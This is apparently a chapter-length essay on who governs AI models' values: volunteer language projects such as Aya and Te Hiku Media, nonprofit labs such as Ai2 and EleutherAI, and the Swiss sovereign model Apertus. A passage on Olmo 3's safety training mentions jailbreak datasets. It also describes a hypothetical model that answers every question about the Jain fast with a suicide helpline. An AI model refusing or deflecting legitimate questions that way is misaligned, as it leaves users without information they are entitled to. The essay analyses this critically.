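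The remaining option is to do without the company. *Community Models*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes tools that any group can use to write a constitution and shape a model with it. The approach works with open models, so a group doesn't have to ask a developer to adopt its text. People who fork a model together can use the tools to agree on how their copy should behave, and to revise that agreement later. But they would still have to find the computers to train and run the model, and persuade people to use it instead of Claude or ChatGPT.

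## Language communities and the models built from their data

A survey company assembled the Americans who wrote principles for Anthropic, and they never met as a group. Speakers of Māori or Malagasy, by contrast, were a group long before anyone trained a language model, so they ought to do well on the membership test. But usually only a few dozen speakers work on a given project, even when the language has millions.

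Language communities can have very different amounts of power over the models built from their data. They may only contribute data, leaving someone else to decide what happens to it. This was mostly the role of the volunteers in Aya, a project begun by the company Cohere. They may also control the data, deciding who can use it and on what terms, which is what the Esethu license from South Africa attempts to do. Or they may control the model itself, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does, along with its data.

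### How volunteers wrote Aya's data

Models learn to follow instructions from examples of prompts and good answers, and until recently nearly all of them were in English. Cohere's research arm, now called Cohere Labs, set out to collect examples in 101 languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. Anyone fluent in one of the languages could join without knowing anything about AI, and almost half used a phone.

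Six volunteer Regional Leads ran the recruitment. The project invited them from people already active in its own research community or in other open science work. The leads then selected 84 Language Ambassadors, who had to be native speakers. The ambassadors found contributors, suggested sources of text and held working sessions. The contributors did not elect either group, and some languages had no ambassador.

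An example went through several hands:

1. A contributor wrote a prompt and an answer, preferably about their own culture. One Igbo prompt asks how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival.
2. Another speaker marked the pair with a thumbs up or down, and could edit it.
3. A further speaker rated the edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better).
4. The project published all the original examples and any edit that changed at least five characters, provided the language had 50 contributions or more.

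Halfway through, the organizers introduced a score to reward quality as well as quantity:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + A × C

Here E is the number of examples a person edited, Q is the average rating of those edits, C is the number of new examples the person wrote, and A is the share of them that other speakers approved. Someone who made 200 edits with an average rating of 4 and wrote 100 new examples, 90 percent of them approved, would score 200 + 90 = 290. If the average rating fell to 3, the edits would add nothing to the score. Contributors wrote longer answers after the score appeared, as the guidelines encouraged them to.

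The result was 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Telugu speakers included as many poems as they could find in Sathakam, a traditional form about which chatbots had little information. But contributions were very uneven. Malagasy had 14,597 examples, while Kurdish had 79. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each depended on one person, which made peer review impossible.

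### What Cohere decided

Aya took its list of target languages from mT5, an older Google model that covered 101 languages. Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, was not on the list, but its speakers contributed so much that the project added it to the dataset. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the researchers still had to leave Wolof out of the training. In BigScience, by contrast, any three fluent speakers could add a language to BLOOM's training data.

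The volunteers' examples also make up only about 0.04 percent of the full Aya collection. Most of its 513 million examples are machine translations and older datasets that contributors helped rewrite as instructions. Developers can give a small, good dataset extra weight in training, but the people training the model decided whether to do so. Members could take on new roles and lead work that interested them, and Singh and colleagues call the project "decentralized and democratic", but they describe no vote by contributors on the training, the safety rules or the license.

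The first Aya model did better than earlier open multilingual models, including BigScience's BLOOMZ. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team found that adding so many languages hurt performance, so Cohere limited the next model, Aya-23, to 23. That may have been a good technical decision, but it left out most of the languages whose speakers had volunteered.

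Coverage has since grown again. In February 2026 Cohere launched Tiny Aya, a family of small models for more than 70 languages that can run without an internet connection, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages*. One version specializes in languages of Africa and West Asia, according to Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time*. Researchers have already used the family's base model as a starting point for studying reasoning in many languages, in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026).

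Tiny Aya's results are mixed. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), it answered 67 percent of questions correctly on the Serbian version of Belebele, a reading test, compared with 46 percent for a Llama model of similar size and 82 percent for a slightly larger Qwen model from Alibaba. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested knowledge of the languages themselves. Compared with other models of up to 9 billion parameters, Tiny Aya was strongest in the languages with the most data and weak in those with little or a moderate amount, whose speakers Aya was most meant to help.

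Cohere's control over Tiny Aya is clearest in the model's license. The volunteers' dataset is under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-global* forbids commercial use of the model and requires users to follow the company's acceptable-use policy. Aya's ambassador for Malagasy planned events where people would use the dataset to build voice apps for speakers who cannot read. A Malagasy company may sell such an app if it trains its own model on the data, but it needs Cohere's permission to sell one built on Tiny Aya.

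Aya therefore has an unusually good record of who took part, but the participants had little authority. They decided what their own examples said, and their arguments with the coordinators about which varieties counted as separate languages sometimes changed the data, but Cohere made nearly all the later decisions.

### Licenses that keep control of data

Some communities want more say over what happens to their data. The best-known statement of that aim is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Privacy law usually relies on each individual's consent, whereas CARE, as Garrido-Merchán notes, asserts collective control. The difference matters for language because one person can consent to a recording that contains a song or a prayer belonging to many. Someone still has to turn the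 principles into rules about particular data.

In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), mainly from the South African company Lelapa AI, propose a license for language data as an alternative to the usual open and proprietary ones. They argue that an open license favors those with the most computing power, who are seldom African, while a proprietary one may lock out African developers too. They tested their license on ten hours of recorded isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers.

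A British firm could use the recordings for research for free, but would have to share anything it built from them on the same terms. To sell an isiXhosa phone assistant, it would have to apply to the project's data partner for a commercial license and pay a fee. All the proceeds must go toward producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language. A firm in Nairobi would also need a commercial license but would pay nothing.

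Rajab and colleagues define a company as African if it is both registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it is elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The second criterion includes Africans abroad. But the definition favors the continent's businesses rather than isiXhosa speakers, so a Kenyan company with no isiXhosa speakers pays nothing.

The framework describes native-speaking communities as the owners of the data, but its curators remain the stewards, and its published terms give speakers no vote on fees or customers. The project paid eight people to make the recordings, about one for every million native speakers. Their work reduced the word error rate of a Meta speech-recognition model from 35.6 to 31.0 percent.

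The paper projects that reinvested fees could turn ten hours of speech into 893 within a year, which looks doubtful. It assumes that monthly revenue starts at 1 percent of the original cost and grows by 20 percent each quarter. A year's revenue would then be about 16 percent of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The fees could still help, but they would probably not replace grants for a long time.

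Rajab and colleagues drew on Māori licenses and on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, by the legal scholar Chijioke Okorie and colleagues. That license also sets different terms for users depending on where they are.

| Mechanism | Who grants permission | Terms | Where benefits go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | The Indigenous people concerned | Left to each people | To that people collectively |
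| Nwulite Obodo license | Whoever licenses the dataset | Freer for users in developing countries | Users elsewhere are to share benefits with the community |
| Esethu license | The project's data partner | Free for research; a fee for commercial users outside Africa | Into more African-language data |
| Te Hiku Media's guardianship license | Te Hiku Media, or whoever uploaded the data | Uses must fit Māori values and protocols | To Māori and the revival of their language |

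Once a company has downloaded the data, these rules are as hard to enforce as BLOOM's license. Esethu at least names someone to apply to and pay, which BLOOM's license did not. But a community has much more control if it keeps the files.

### Te Hiku Media keeps the model too

Te Hiku Media, a charity based in the town of Kaitaia, had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews by 2017, but typing them out by hand was slow. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts how the charity built an automatic transcription tool with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, using money from the Ka Hao Fund, a government program for Māori technology.

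Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. It then needed far more voices, including those of children and learners. In a ten-day campaign, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku promised the speakers that it would be the guardian of their audio but they would still own it, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). One data scientist on the project thought only a Māori organization could have done this.

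The Māori word for a guardian is *kaitiaki*, and Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga License sets out what guardianship means for each of Te Hiku's tools. For Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of the recordings people share. It may use them to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit the license's values and the revival of the language. For Kaituhi, the transcription tool, whoever uploads the audio remains its guardian, so a family can transcribe a grandmother's stories and keep control of them. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data*, adds that outside developers who connect to Te Hiku's speech service may not use it for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own Māori language collections.

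These terms are stricter than open source because Te Hiku Media thinks openness does not benefit everyone equally. It argues that colonization held back Māori technology, so simply opening its tools would let Māori be "colonised digitally". It has refused offers from large technology companies. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, as saying, "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

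Te Hiku can enforce its terms more easily than BigScience could. Developers send audio to its service and get text back, so Te Hiku doesn't need to go to court to cut off someone who breaks its terms. The model is also accurate enough to use. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

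Of the language projects, Te Hiku comes closest to self-government. It belongs to tribes that have their own membership rules, and it makes, changes and applies the terms on which others use its model. But its owners are not the same people as those who recorded their voices for it. Te Hiku states that its license for Kaituhi "will evolve as we see fit", and a contributor from a southern tribe would have no obvious way to object. The model also has few values to govern, because transcribing speech involves choices about spelling but not moral questions such as whether fasting to death is suicide.

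### Masakhane and the choice of what to work on

A group can also have power over which questions researchers ask. Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a network of volunteers who thought Africans should lead research on African languages. Speakers and translators, many with no formal training in the field, took part as researchers in its early work on machine translation. Singh and colleagues describe the result as a dataset in 30 African languages. They cite the work under ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", which comes before the individual names.

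Control of the agenda includes the power to withhold data. Members of Masakhane helped translate more than 5,000 sentences between English and Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo spoken in Namibia and Angola. According to Rajab and colleagues, the team could not release the translations because no African-centered license existed that would benefit the people who made them. A volunteer for Aya could stop contributing but could not withhold the data for a whole language.

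Masakhane has since set up a nonprofit foundation, and its African Languages Hub has paid staff and grants from funders including Google's philanthropic arm. Salaries let people who can't afford to volunteer do the work, but the grants also give funders influence over which languages and tasks come first. Masakhane's members have trained translation systems, though the network is better known for datasets and tests, such as MasakhaNEWS, which tests whether a model can sort African news articles by topic. Masakhane does not appear to run a general-purpose chatbot, so it has more influence over how other developers measure and improve their models than over how any one model behaves.

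### Unpaid work and extraction

Critics argue that participatory AI can be a euphemism for unpaid labor. A company invites people to help save their language, they supply data that it could not easily buy, and the company keeps the model. Rajab and colleagues similarly write that collecting data from communities like theirs can often be exploitative.

Aya is an obvious target for criticism over unpaid work. Its volunteers received certificates and project clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, while Cohere paid annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct translated test questions. If each of the 204,114 volunteer examples took five minutes, paying for them at that rate would have cost about half a million Canadian dollars. The organizers could not send gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and gave up on sending them to Palestine when shipping a single T-shirt would have cost an estimated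 294 US dollars.

Singh and colleagues reply that the volunteers wanted their languages to have a place in the digital economy and were not there for money. Some wrote examples with their grandparents. Cohere also gave the dataset away, so its competitors and the speakers can use it. Giving it away is a good answer to the charge that Cohere took the data for itself, but a weaker answer to the charge of unequal benefit, because Cohere can afford to train a model and few Malagasy speakers can.

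The other projects answer the critique differently. Esethu pays its speakers and charges foreign companies. Te Hiku asked for donations too, but promised to use the recordings only for Māori purposes and kept them from other companies. Both approaches have drawbacks. A foreign company that faces a fee may leave isiXhosa out of its product, and the language had only about 61 hours of public speech data to begin with. Esethu's free research license reduces this risk. Some communities may also reasonably prefer a worse product to losing control.

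However, paying contributors does not by itself give them power over a model. Esethu's eight speakers earned a fair wage but had no vote. If Cohere had paid every volunteer, Aya would have been fairer, but its contributors would have no more control over the model than they do now.

### Who may speak for a language

Even a project that gave its contributors full control would leave out most speakers, who never joined. This matters most when speakers disagree, and they disagree about both the language itself and what a model should say in it.

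Māori has regional dialects, and 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) explains that the word for an ancestor is *tupuna* in some areas and *tipuna* in others. A model with one voice must use one or the other. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, did not want a generic "pan-Māori" voice, so he and a student built a voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect instead. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes it as a template that other tribes can use for their own dialects. An unrestricted gift from Google paid for the work.

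The voice belongs to one respected speaker who recorded thousands of sentences, so releasing it would affect her family and her tribes as well. Keegan has not released it publicly. He is discussing its future with the three tribes she is affiliated with, because he thinks they should be its guardians rather than the university. He is thus looking to groups that existed before the project, and that people outside it already recognize, to speak for the dialect.

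That works for dialects because each group can have its own voice, so no group has to outvote another. It is harder for languages whose speakers have no equivalent of a tribe, or whose groups are too small to each build a model. In such cases, the speakers who contribute data set the standard for the rest. Aya's Malay data has no contributions in several dialects that are widely spoken in Malaysia, and Singh and colleagues warn that its French examples may reflect France much more than Senegal or Québec.

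Religious norms are harder still. Many Jains speak Gujarati, one of Aya's languages, but so do many Muslims and far more Hindus. Suppose a Jain volunteer writes an answer describing *sallekhana*, the fast to death, as a holy way to die, and another volunteer rewrites it to call the practice suicide. Under Aya's rules, the dataset would include both versions. No one would have settled the dispute, and the model would learn a mixture that depended on how many people wrote each kind of answer and how the developers weighted them.

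The contributors have a poor claim to settle the question for everyone. Fluency in a language does not give them authority over a religion, and more than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were men. A representative sample of Gujarati speakers would be fairer in one respect, but Jains would be a small minority in it, and the others could outvote them about their own vow. A Jain council could explain the doctrine with authority, but it has a weaker claim to decide what a hospital's chatbot tells a patient who may be depressed. Some Jains would also disagree with the council.

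The difficulty comes partly from treating everyone who speaks a language as one community. Gujarati speakers share an interest in a model that writes good Gujarati, and a body of speakers could reasonably govern spelling, vocabulary and the use of donated recordings. But Gujarati speakers follow different religions, so that body should not choose one religious answer as the default for all of them. It could require the model to describe the disagreement accurately and attribute each view to the people who hold it, and Jains could review how the model describes Jain views.

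People who never joined a project would still need a way to object to its model. The project can make this easier by claiming to represent only its contributors, publishing who they are, and letting other speakers of the language challenge the model's answers later. Aya did a good job of publishing who its contributors were. Handling later challenges requires an organization that still exists when a complaint arrives and has the power to change the model.

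## To whom nonprofit and grassroots labs answer

Several labs without shareholders could handle complaints from the people their models affect. EleutherAI and Ai2 are American nonprofits, SpeakLeash is a Polish foundation, and Marin is a research project that works in public. All four publish far more about their models than most companies do, but publishing does not oblige them to act on a complaint.

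### Accountability, transparency and good intentions

A lab is accountable to any person or group that can demand reasons for what it did and impose a consequence if the reasons are not good enough. The consequence might be dismissing a director, withholding money or blocking a release.

Suppose a Jain user finds that an Ai2 model answers every question about *sallekhana*, the fast to death, with a suicide helpline. Ai2 is transparent about its training data, which it publishes, so she can search for the examples that taught the model to do this. If she complains, the staff may correct the data out of goodwill. But Ai2 is accountable to her only if she can do something when the staff refuse to correct it.

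Accountability can exist without transparency, as when a chief executive answers to a board behind closed doors. It is also always owed to particular people, so a lab can answer fully to its main donor and not at all to its users. Anyone can read the code of an open-source software project, but Noori and colleagues note that most such projects have no formal accountability to their communities.

American nonprofits are legally accountable to public officials. A state attorney general can sue directors who misuse a charity's assets, and the IRS can revoke the charity's tax exemption. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it reorganized its commercial arm in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware questioned the plan for months and won concessions before letting it proceed. But these officials protect a charity's money and purpose, so they are unlikely to intervene over how a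 chatbot describes a religious vow.

### Who pays and who decides

None of the four labs appears to let its contributors elect the leaders or veto a decision. In other respects they differ:

| Lab | Legal form | Who leads it | Who pays | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | US public charity | A board and an executive director | Companies and individual donors | The core team |
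| Ai2 | US nonprofit that files as a private foundation | A board that includes the chair of its main donor | A foundation from Paul Allen's fortune, the US government and Nvidia | Executives and research staff |
| Marin | Research project that began at Stanford University | Its lead researchers | Google, mainly with computing time | The maintainers, after public review |
| SpeakLeash | Polish foundation | Its founders and board | Public supercomputing centers, and volunteers with their time | The founders |

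EleutherAI began in 2020 as a Discord server where volunteers tried to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. In its mission statement, EleutherAI rejects the idea that decisions about AI should belong only to "the employees of a handful of companies". Its proposed remedy is to let independent researchers study the models, which is a more modest aim than letting the public govern them.

According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the volunteers produced 28 papers and trained dozens of models in 18 months. But when EleutherAI announced in 2023 that it would become a nonprofit, it explained that most of them could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. Many core members had already left. The NonProfit Times reported that three groups had founded their own organizations, including the alignment company Conjecture, whose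 founders had also helped found EleutherAI.

The new nonprofit could pay people. The Decoder lists its first funders as the investor Nat Friedman and five companies, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva, so no single funder could easily dictate terms. However, the change also moved decisions toward salaried staff, much as deadlines had done in BigScience. The core team controls the main software libraries, and the organization's tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, reports no separate committees. The board reviews and approves the filing. A volunteer who dislikes a decision can argue on Discord or leave.

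Marin gives outsiders more of a part in the research itself. Percy Liang and other Stanford researchers launched it in 2025 as an "open lab". Linåker and colleagues describe it as taking the working methods of open-source software and applying them to the development of a model from the first day. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. Someone opens an issue on GitHub to explain what they want to test and why.
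2. They submit a pull request, which is a proposal to add code, with the exact settings of the experiment.
3. Other people review the proposal in public and can ask for changes.
4. A maintainer accepts it, and the experiment runs on the project's computers while anyone watches the results.

This procedure comes closer to accountability than publishing a finished model does, because an outside reviewer can demand reasons before the money is spent and the answer stays on the record. But the reviewer can't impose a consequence if the maintainers go ahead despite a good objection. On GitHub, only people with special permission can accept a pull request, and someone also has to grant the computing time.

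SpeakLeash started in 2022, when Polish volunteers set out to collect a terabyte of Polish text. SpeakLeash then used the text to train Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Volunteers gather and clean text, write instructions and test the results, while the founders make the critical decisions about training.

SpeakLeash's legal form, a foundation, reinforces that division. Under Polish law a foundation has founders and a board but no members, whereas an association's highest authority is the general assembly of its members. If SpeakLeash's volunteers had formed an association, they would have had the right to replace its leaders. A foundation has advantages, since it can sign agreements quickly and a sudden influx of new members cannot take it over. But it gives a volunteer who has cleaned Polish text for three years no more formal power than someone who has only downloaded Bielik.

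### Ai2 and its donors

Ai2 is by far the richest of the four. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in Seattle in 2014. His company Vulcan and later his estate supported it, and its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that carries out his instructions, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

Tax data in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* put Ai2's 2024 revenue at $206 million, 99 percent of it from contributions. That is about 70 times the $2.8 million that Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute* gives for EleutherAI. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024 and ended the year with $81 million in net assets, enough for less than seven months of spending at that rate. For 2023 and 2024, it filed the tax return used by private foundations, which typically depend on one or a few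 donors. A public charity like EleutherAI normally has to show broader support.

Jody Allen, Paul Allen's sister, chairs the Fund and also sits on Ai2's board, as Ai2's *About us* shows. The Fund, Ai2's main donor, can therefore question Ai2's managers through her board seat as well as withdraw its money. The Fund's control may have increased in 2026. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the Fund was moving from annual support for the whole institute to grants for particular proposals, and that it was expected to favor practical applications over open general-purpose models. The Fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that its own strategy was still under development. If the sources are right, Ai2 will be fully accountable to a foundation, because it will have to justify each project to the Fund, which can turn any of them down.

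A second source of money has reduced the dependence somewhat. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), and the computing cluster, which uses Nvidia's chips, began operating in May 2026. The award averages about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. That could support a modeling team but could not replace the Fund.

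Ai2's leaders left before the cluster opened. On March 12, 2026, the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies was the best use of donations. Within weeks Microsoft had hired Farhadi, chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two senior researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-leader of OLMo.

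Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, was already on Ai2's board, according to GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI* (2025). GeekWire does not link Lee to the hires, but an outside body would want to ask about this kind of overlap, and Ai2's contributors have no body that could do so.

It is less clear how far Ai2's direction has changed. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive. AI Engineer's profile *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, which cites figures from August, still lists him in the post. Of the nine announcements Ai2 listed from August to November 2026, six concerned robotics, the Earth or tools for scientists. That fits the Fund's reported preferences, but Farhadi was already talking about moving from models to practical solutions in early 2025, before the Fund's public launch. Ai2 has also kept working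 on language models. In October it released software for training large ones, and on November 30 it introduced Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training.

### How values enter Olmo 3

Ai2 needs donors' support to build a model, but its researchers decide how the model behaves. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and promises "full traceability back to training data" in the paper *Olmo 3*. Ai2 made several versions from the same base model, including Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Ai2 post-trains both in three stages, first on sample answers, then on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and finally on the model's own answers, which a program or another model scores.

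Olmo 3 learned much of what it refuses from the safety examples in the first stage. Ai2 took these largely from three collections that its researchers and their university colleagues had already published. CoCoNot covers five kinds of request that a model should not simply obey: those that are dangerous, incomplete, unanswerable, or impossible for the model to carry out, and those that treat the model as a person. WildJailbreak contains attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, along with harmless requests that look harmful, so that the model does not learn to refuse too much. WildGuardMix covers risks such as privacy violations and hateful language.

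These categories are value judgments. Researchers decided that a model should correct a user who treats it as a person, and they drew the line between dangerous questions and ones that only sound dangerous. OpenAI's models generated much of the text in the original collections.

Another company's model has an even more direct influence in the second stage. For the Think version, Ai2 generally took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, and the rejected answer from a very small one. This method relies on the larger model usually being better, which is a safe assumption in mathematics, where it makes fewer mistakes. On a disputed question, such as whether *sallekhana* is suicide, a model's size doesn't indicate whether its answer is right, but the training can still push Olmo toward the large Qwen model's answer.

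Ai2 does not appear to have written a constitution for Olmo 3. The model's values are scattered across many training examples, but outsiders can trace them once somebody notices a problem. A researcher could find every training example that mentions fasting, remove the ones that treat it as a crisis, and repeat the post-training to see what changes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows outsiders to do that with its main models.

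Open post-training work has been falling behind. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, left Ai2 in 2026 and wrote in *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been. He had not managed to start another large post-training project at Ai2 after Olmo 3.

### The argument that a nonprofit is a better guardian

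Many people would still trust Ai2 with a model's values sooner than they would trust a company. Their case can be put like this:

1. A company answers to investors who want a return, so it has a reason to give up any value that costs it money.
2. A nonprofit has no investors and may not pay out profits, so it lacks that reason.
3. An organization that lacks that reason will keep to its values more reliably.
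4. Therefore a nonprofit is a better guardian of a model's values than a company is.

Investors do put this pressure on companies, but companies also answer to customers. A hospital that pays for a model and dislikes its refusals can switch to another supplier, and the company will want to know why. Ai2's users pay nothing, so its income doesn't fall when they leave. Making a model free therefore removes a weak kind of accountability along with the profit motive. That accountability was never worth much to small groups, though, because no company is likely to lose a large contract over how its model treats a Jain vow.

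Premise 2 is right about profit. "We're not selling anything," Farhadi told GeekWire in 2025. But a lab with one large donor has a strong reason to do what that donor wants. There is no public evidence that any donor has told Ai2 what Olmo should refuse. The reported disagreement was about whether general-purpose models were worth the expense. Still, if a lab stops training such models, it no longer has any model values to protect. EleutherAI's wider range of donors protects it better, but its $2.8 million a year pays for very little training.

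Nonprofit status does not always last. OpenAI's founders gave the same reasons for choosing it in 2015 that people now give for trusting Ai2. Within four years they decided they needed more capital than donors would provide and set up a commercial arm to raise it.

The third premise depends heavily on the board. In many American nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their successors. Such a board can protect the founder's purpose for decades, and it is hard to capture, unlike an open membership. If everyone who joined EleutherAI's Discord server had a vote, a company could tell its employees to sign up. But keeping to a set of values is good only if they are the right ones for the people they affect. A self-appointing board could follow its mission faithfully and still be badly wrong about what a Jain patient needs to hear, and patients could not vote it out.

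A lab's values also depend on the people who know how to train them into a model, and those people can leave. Lambert sees a systemic problem in which scientists can't easily get support for bold public-interest work, and he does not blame colleagues who go to companies. Ai2 paid Farhadi about $2.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, so low pay hardly explains all of his departure. Microsoft could offer far more computing power. But Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has come back to lead its research.

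The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a nonprofit is free of one source of pressure and exposed to others. Even if the original conclusion were true, it would not make these labs self-governing. A guardian looks after the interests of people who did not choose it and cannot dismiss it, but a lab meets the test of collective choice only if those people make the rules themselves.

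### Whether publishing everything is enough

Defenders of open labs reply, with good reason, that if a lab publishes its data, code and methods, outsiders don't need to trust its board, because they can check the model and rebuild it. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its releases to find unintended behavior, gaps in medical knowledge and passages of human writing that its models reuse. Publication also limits what a donor or a rival can take away. Microsoft could hire the people who made Olmo, but Olmo's training data and code stayed public.

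Rebuilding is realistic for some stages of training. In 2024 Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3 base model, aiming to beat Meta's own post-training. It released the result, Tülu 3, with its data and recipe, so a smaller group could copy the procedure and change the safety examples. Published experiments also save later groups money. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model, and a group that can read the results need not repeat that work.

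But this reply is a defense of openness, and a company can also publish everything, as Hugging Face largely does with SmolLM. The reply shows that a fully open lab is safer to rely on than a secretive one, whether or not either makes a profit.

Checking also gives people only the information they need to hold a lab accountable, not the power to do it. A researcher who finds a harmful pattern in Olmo's data can publish it, and Ai2 will probably respond, since it wants researchers to trust and use its models. The National Science Foundation might add some pressure, because it pays Ai2 to serve scientists and can ask what went wrong if they complain. A Jain patient has no similar institution to press her case, and a fork would not change the model her hospital uses.

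The labs could give outsiders some power without handing them every technical decision. Marin, which already records objections and replies, could let any two reviewers from outside the core team hold up a change to the safety data until contributors vote on it. SpeakLeash's volunteers could form an association, and the foundation could let it appoint some of the board. Ai2 could promise a reasoned answer to every documented complaint about Olmo's values, and let an independent panel delay the next release if the answer was poor. These measures would take time, which is scarce for labs that are already behind, but they would delay only the choice of values and not the rest of the engineering.

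## Whose values national and sovereign models carry

States fund or commission sovereign models to depend less on foreign suppliers. Part of the appeal of these models is that the people they affect can vote out the government, a power they don't have over a nonprofit lab's board. A public university also lasts longer than a volunteer workshop and is less likely to depend on one donor.

Supporters make three different claims for these models. The first is that the state or its institutions control the computers, the expertise and the model, so no foreign company can take the model away. The second is that the model can use the nation's languages and describe its customs, and that its answers are in keeping with them. The third is that citizens decide the model's values.

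Politicians often treat these claims as one. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium to build a very large European model. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said this would show that Europe could match the best "while staying true to our values". The Commission's announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), does not explain who will decide what those values are.

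A model can fit a nation's views without the nation having any control over it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading commercial models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and told them to vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the result in 47 of them, while xAI's Grok matched 60 percent. GPT-5.4 may have learned some of the results during training, so its score probably overstates how well it reflects Swiss opinion. Whatever the score, Swiss voters have no control over OpenAI, which could change the model at any time.

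Building a model domestically also does not guarantee that it will reflect local values. In a second test, Barmettler gave a Swiss political questionnaire to 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. A model's country of origin did not predict its political position. The models' answers were more alike than those of Swiss politicians from the same party. None of the models was Swiss, so one that its developers had deliberately aimed at Swiss values might have answered differently.

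### Who runs Apertus

Apertus is the best case for examining all three claims because its developers wrote down the values they wanted and published how they trained the model on them. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026.

The claim about supply is largely true of Apertus. Its developers trained it from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, although the chips came from the American company Nvidia. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the money came from CSCS and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, contributed as a partner.

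EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) names three researchers as the project's leaders: Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. Jaggi also sits on the steering committee of the wider Swiss AI Initiative.

In his talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026) warned against leaving AI to foreign companies because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". He is right, but this also applies inside Switzerland, where his own team trains the model and so decides its values and refusals.

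Apertus does give one group of outsiders a real power, which is to keep their text out. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated programs what they may collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules that were in force when somebody collected the page, so an owner who objects later is too late. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, describe a stricter method:

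1. They ranked websites by how much text each one supplied, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file barred AI programs, they removed that site's blocked text from everything collected between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they could not find a file, they treated the text as usable.

This filter removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also dropped post-training data without a permissive license. In a trial on the smaller model, that second filter lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.466 to 0.435, mostly because of one general-knowledge test. They accept the lower score for the sake of responsible development.

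Whoever runs a website decides whether to opt out, and that may not be the person who wrote the text. A forum's owner can withdraw ten years of other people's posts, or leave them in against the writers' wishes. A Jain temple's small website might fall outside the top million websites, in which case nobody checked its file for an opt-out. An owner who withdraws text still cannot control what the model learns about the subject from everyone else.

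### What the Swiss AI Charter says

The project's constitution is the Swiss AI Charter, which is a little over two pages long. *Apertus* (2025), the first technical report, prints version 1.0, dated August 2025. The project team wrote the charter, drawing on values it found in Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, including neutrality, federalism, multilingualism and consensus.

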